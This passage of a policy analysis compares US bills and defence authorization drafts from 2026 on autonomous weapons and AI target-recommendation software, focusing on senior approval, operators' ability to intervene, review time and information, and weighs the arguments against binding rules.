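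Another clause is meant to exempt urgent defence against incoming rockets and missiles when no harm to people is foreseeable. Its second item is just "unmanned aircraft systems", so as written the clause exempts drones themselves, though the drafters presumably meant defence against them.

### Gillibrand's bill

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill S. 4656, avoids the main gap by regulating uses of AI instead of kinds of weapon. It would designate "intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations" as a high-consequence application. An official at the level of an Under Secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve such an application in writing before it could be deployed in operations. That official would have to ensure that requirements including testing, legal review, logging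 and fallback procedures were met. The Pentagon would normally notify Congress at least 15 days before first deploying a category of application, but could do so up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

The bill's list of what an accountable decision-maker must have resembles the five conditions for an effective intervention point, but it omits time. It includes the "authority and practical ability" to pause, override or switch off the system, which covers authority and technical means. Fallback procedures provide some alternative to accepting the output. The decision-maker must also have access to the information needed to understand a recommendation, where technically feasible. But this information concerns the basis of the machine's output, so an officer could understand why the software had nominated the school in Minab without finding out that it was a school.

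S. 4656 is stricter than the HALO Act on autonomous weapons. It would bar the Pentagon from developing, buying or using them, except for local defence, the interception of surface-to-air missiles and non-lethal action against equipment. For any other use, the Pentagon would have to ask Congress to approve the particular weapon and mission by joint resolution, and explain why a semi-autonomous weapon could not do the job. The approval would expire after three years. The bill would fast-track the resolution, with at most ten hours of debate in the Senate, but both chambers would still have to pass it.

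One weakness is that the bill sets no deadline for reviewing applications already in use, so Maven would presumably continue as before until the Pentagon deployed something it considered new.

### The authorization act

Separate bills like these seldom pass, but the authorization act passes almost every year, so it is the most likely route for any of these rules. The act for 2026 already covers some decision-support tools. Basumallik and colleagues explain that it requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, covering performance, testing and compliance with ethical principles. Congress set no minimum scores. The framework is due in June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year. Maven, with 20,000, would qualify, but a tool built for one corps's targeting team of 20 would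 not, although it might nominate as many targets.

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft for 2027 with much more detailed rules on autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene and end an attack. Weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, enough monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of how they selected targets. The draft would put the directive's senior reviews into law. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help identify faults that individual units cannot recognise. For example, if five units each reported one drone that turned towards the wrong vehicle, an analyst could see a pattern in incidents that each unit had attributed to bad luck.

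The draft largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping human authority over lethal force. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the draft is not an attempt to slow it down.

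The Pentagon's operational testing office would have the added duty of making sure that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts. Hegseth had already ordered the office to halve its staff, and this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, though Congress could restore the money.

The House Armed Services Committee's May draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. It lists operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and engagement recommendations. The draft defines its scope more clearly than any of the others, and it could cover all three products in the invented chain.

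The House draft, however, leaves the content to the Pentagon, which would sort systems into categories and set "realistic and combat-effective" rules for operators' intervention. It could decide that 20 seconds was realistic. For the Pentagon's shared AI platforms, a neighbouring section would write into law Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new models. Later wording, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, added procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force.

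| | HALO Act | S. 4656 | Senate committee draft | House committee draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone software that recommends targets | Probably outside | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Senior approval | Three officials, twice; semi-autonomous weapons exempt | One senior official before deployment | Puts the directive's reviews into law | Pentagon decides by category |
| Ability to intervene | Required | Required | Required | Pentagon sets the rules |
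| Information for the person | Data quality and system status | Basis of the output, where feasible | Monitoring data | Not specified |
| Minimum time for review | None; tests may examine it | None | None reported | None |
| Nuclear weapons | No removal of people from the decision chain | No AI in choosing targets or launching | No AI decision to launch | Not covered in its AI policy section |

None of the four is known to require that a reviewer have enough time or information from outside the machine, the two things most often missing when approval becomes a formality. The Senate committee's nuclear ban would also not cover the systems that warn of an attack.

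In the autumn, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to keep strong safeguards in the final act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, appears to be the negotiated text. It includes standards for autonomous systems that protect against small drones, and autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels. We could not establish whether it keeps the Senate committee's design rules, the nuclear ban or the House's extension to targeting software, so we treat all three as proposals.

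### The international position

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or military decision support, although the general law of war applies to both. The UN expert group that agreed on a characterization of autonomous weapons in September 2026 works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so a single state can block a text. The conference in November agreed only to more talks. The 42 states that called for meaningful human control in September 2025 make up a little over a fifth of the UN's members.

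Even a successful treaty on these lines might not cover most targeting software, because when software waits for an officer to press "approve", an operator is intervening, at least formally. Sari's worry about analytical software applies only to programs that feed a weapon that can fire by itself.

Political declarations cover more than laws and directives do because they are not binding. The declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 includes decision support among military uses of AI and calls for governments to train users of these systems to guard against automation bias. However, a government can endorse the declaration and still give its reviewers only 20 seconds per decision.

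Most recently, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement. Almost any existing system would comply with the agreement as Bessent described it, because someone is nearly always involved at some stage. The agreement could still be a useful starting point if the two governments went on to discuss what the person involved must know and be able to stop.

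### The case against binding rules

Opponents of binding rules argue first for speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote Hegseth's January memorandum as saying that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". On this view, delay also kills people, because an enemy rocket launcher may fire while an officer is still checking the file. A safety rule should therefore count those deaths as well as the victims of mistaken strikes.

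The approval process can also be slow. If a supplier released a materially different model every 60 days and each of the HALO Act's two reviews took 45, a version would need 90 days to pass, and by then its successor would already be a month old. The force would always be using outdated software, and its operators might have to work with faults that the supplier had already fixed.

Supporters of the bills can answer the objection about battlefield speed by pointing out that the bills already exempt much of the defence against incoming missiles, where time is shortest. Their answer on approval is weaker. Officials could use a fixed set of old nominations, as in the contract example, to spare routine updates a full review. A model that worked in a truly new way would still have to wait, and supporters should admit this drawback.

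A second argument against binding rules is that they would restrain only the states that obey their own laws and give their rivals an advantage. A U.S. law does not bind China or Russia, and inspectors cannot verify a promise about software the way they can count missile silos. A country could remove the human approval step with a software update the night before a war.

Some safeguards are worth having whatever a rival does, because mistakes help the enemy. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and a missile that hits a school cannot be used against a military target. Records, a clear display and a working abort function take little time in battle. But a long minimum review would reduce the number of targets a force could strike in a day, and in a war against an equal opponent that might decide a battle. Whether the protection is worth the loss depends on how many errors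 reviewers would catch in the extra time.

The argument from flexibility has the best evidence, some of it from the bills themselves. A department can correct a badly worded directive by signing a revision, but a mistake in a statute lasts until Congress passes a new law. The HALO Act's accidental exemption for drones and its overlapping definitions would be awkward even for a year. The technology also changes faster than Congress legislates, so a rule written for today's drones may be a poor fit for agents built on language models.

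Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to reconsider it. They would also consider letting the Pentagon deviate from parts of the law when it has good reason. If the Pentagon had to notify Congress promptly, commanders would have flexibility in emergencies, and there would still be a record of who decided to waive a safeguard.

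The flexibility that lets officials correct a directive with a signature also lets them remove its reviews. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon only 90 days to rewrite the current one. A supplier that has spent two years building an abort function to meet the directive has no assurance that the next version will require it.
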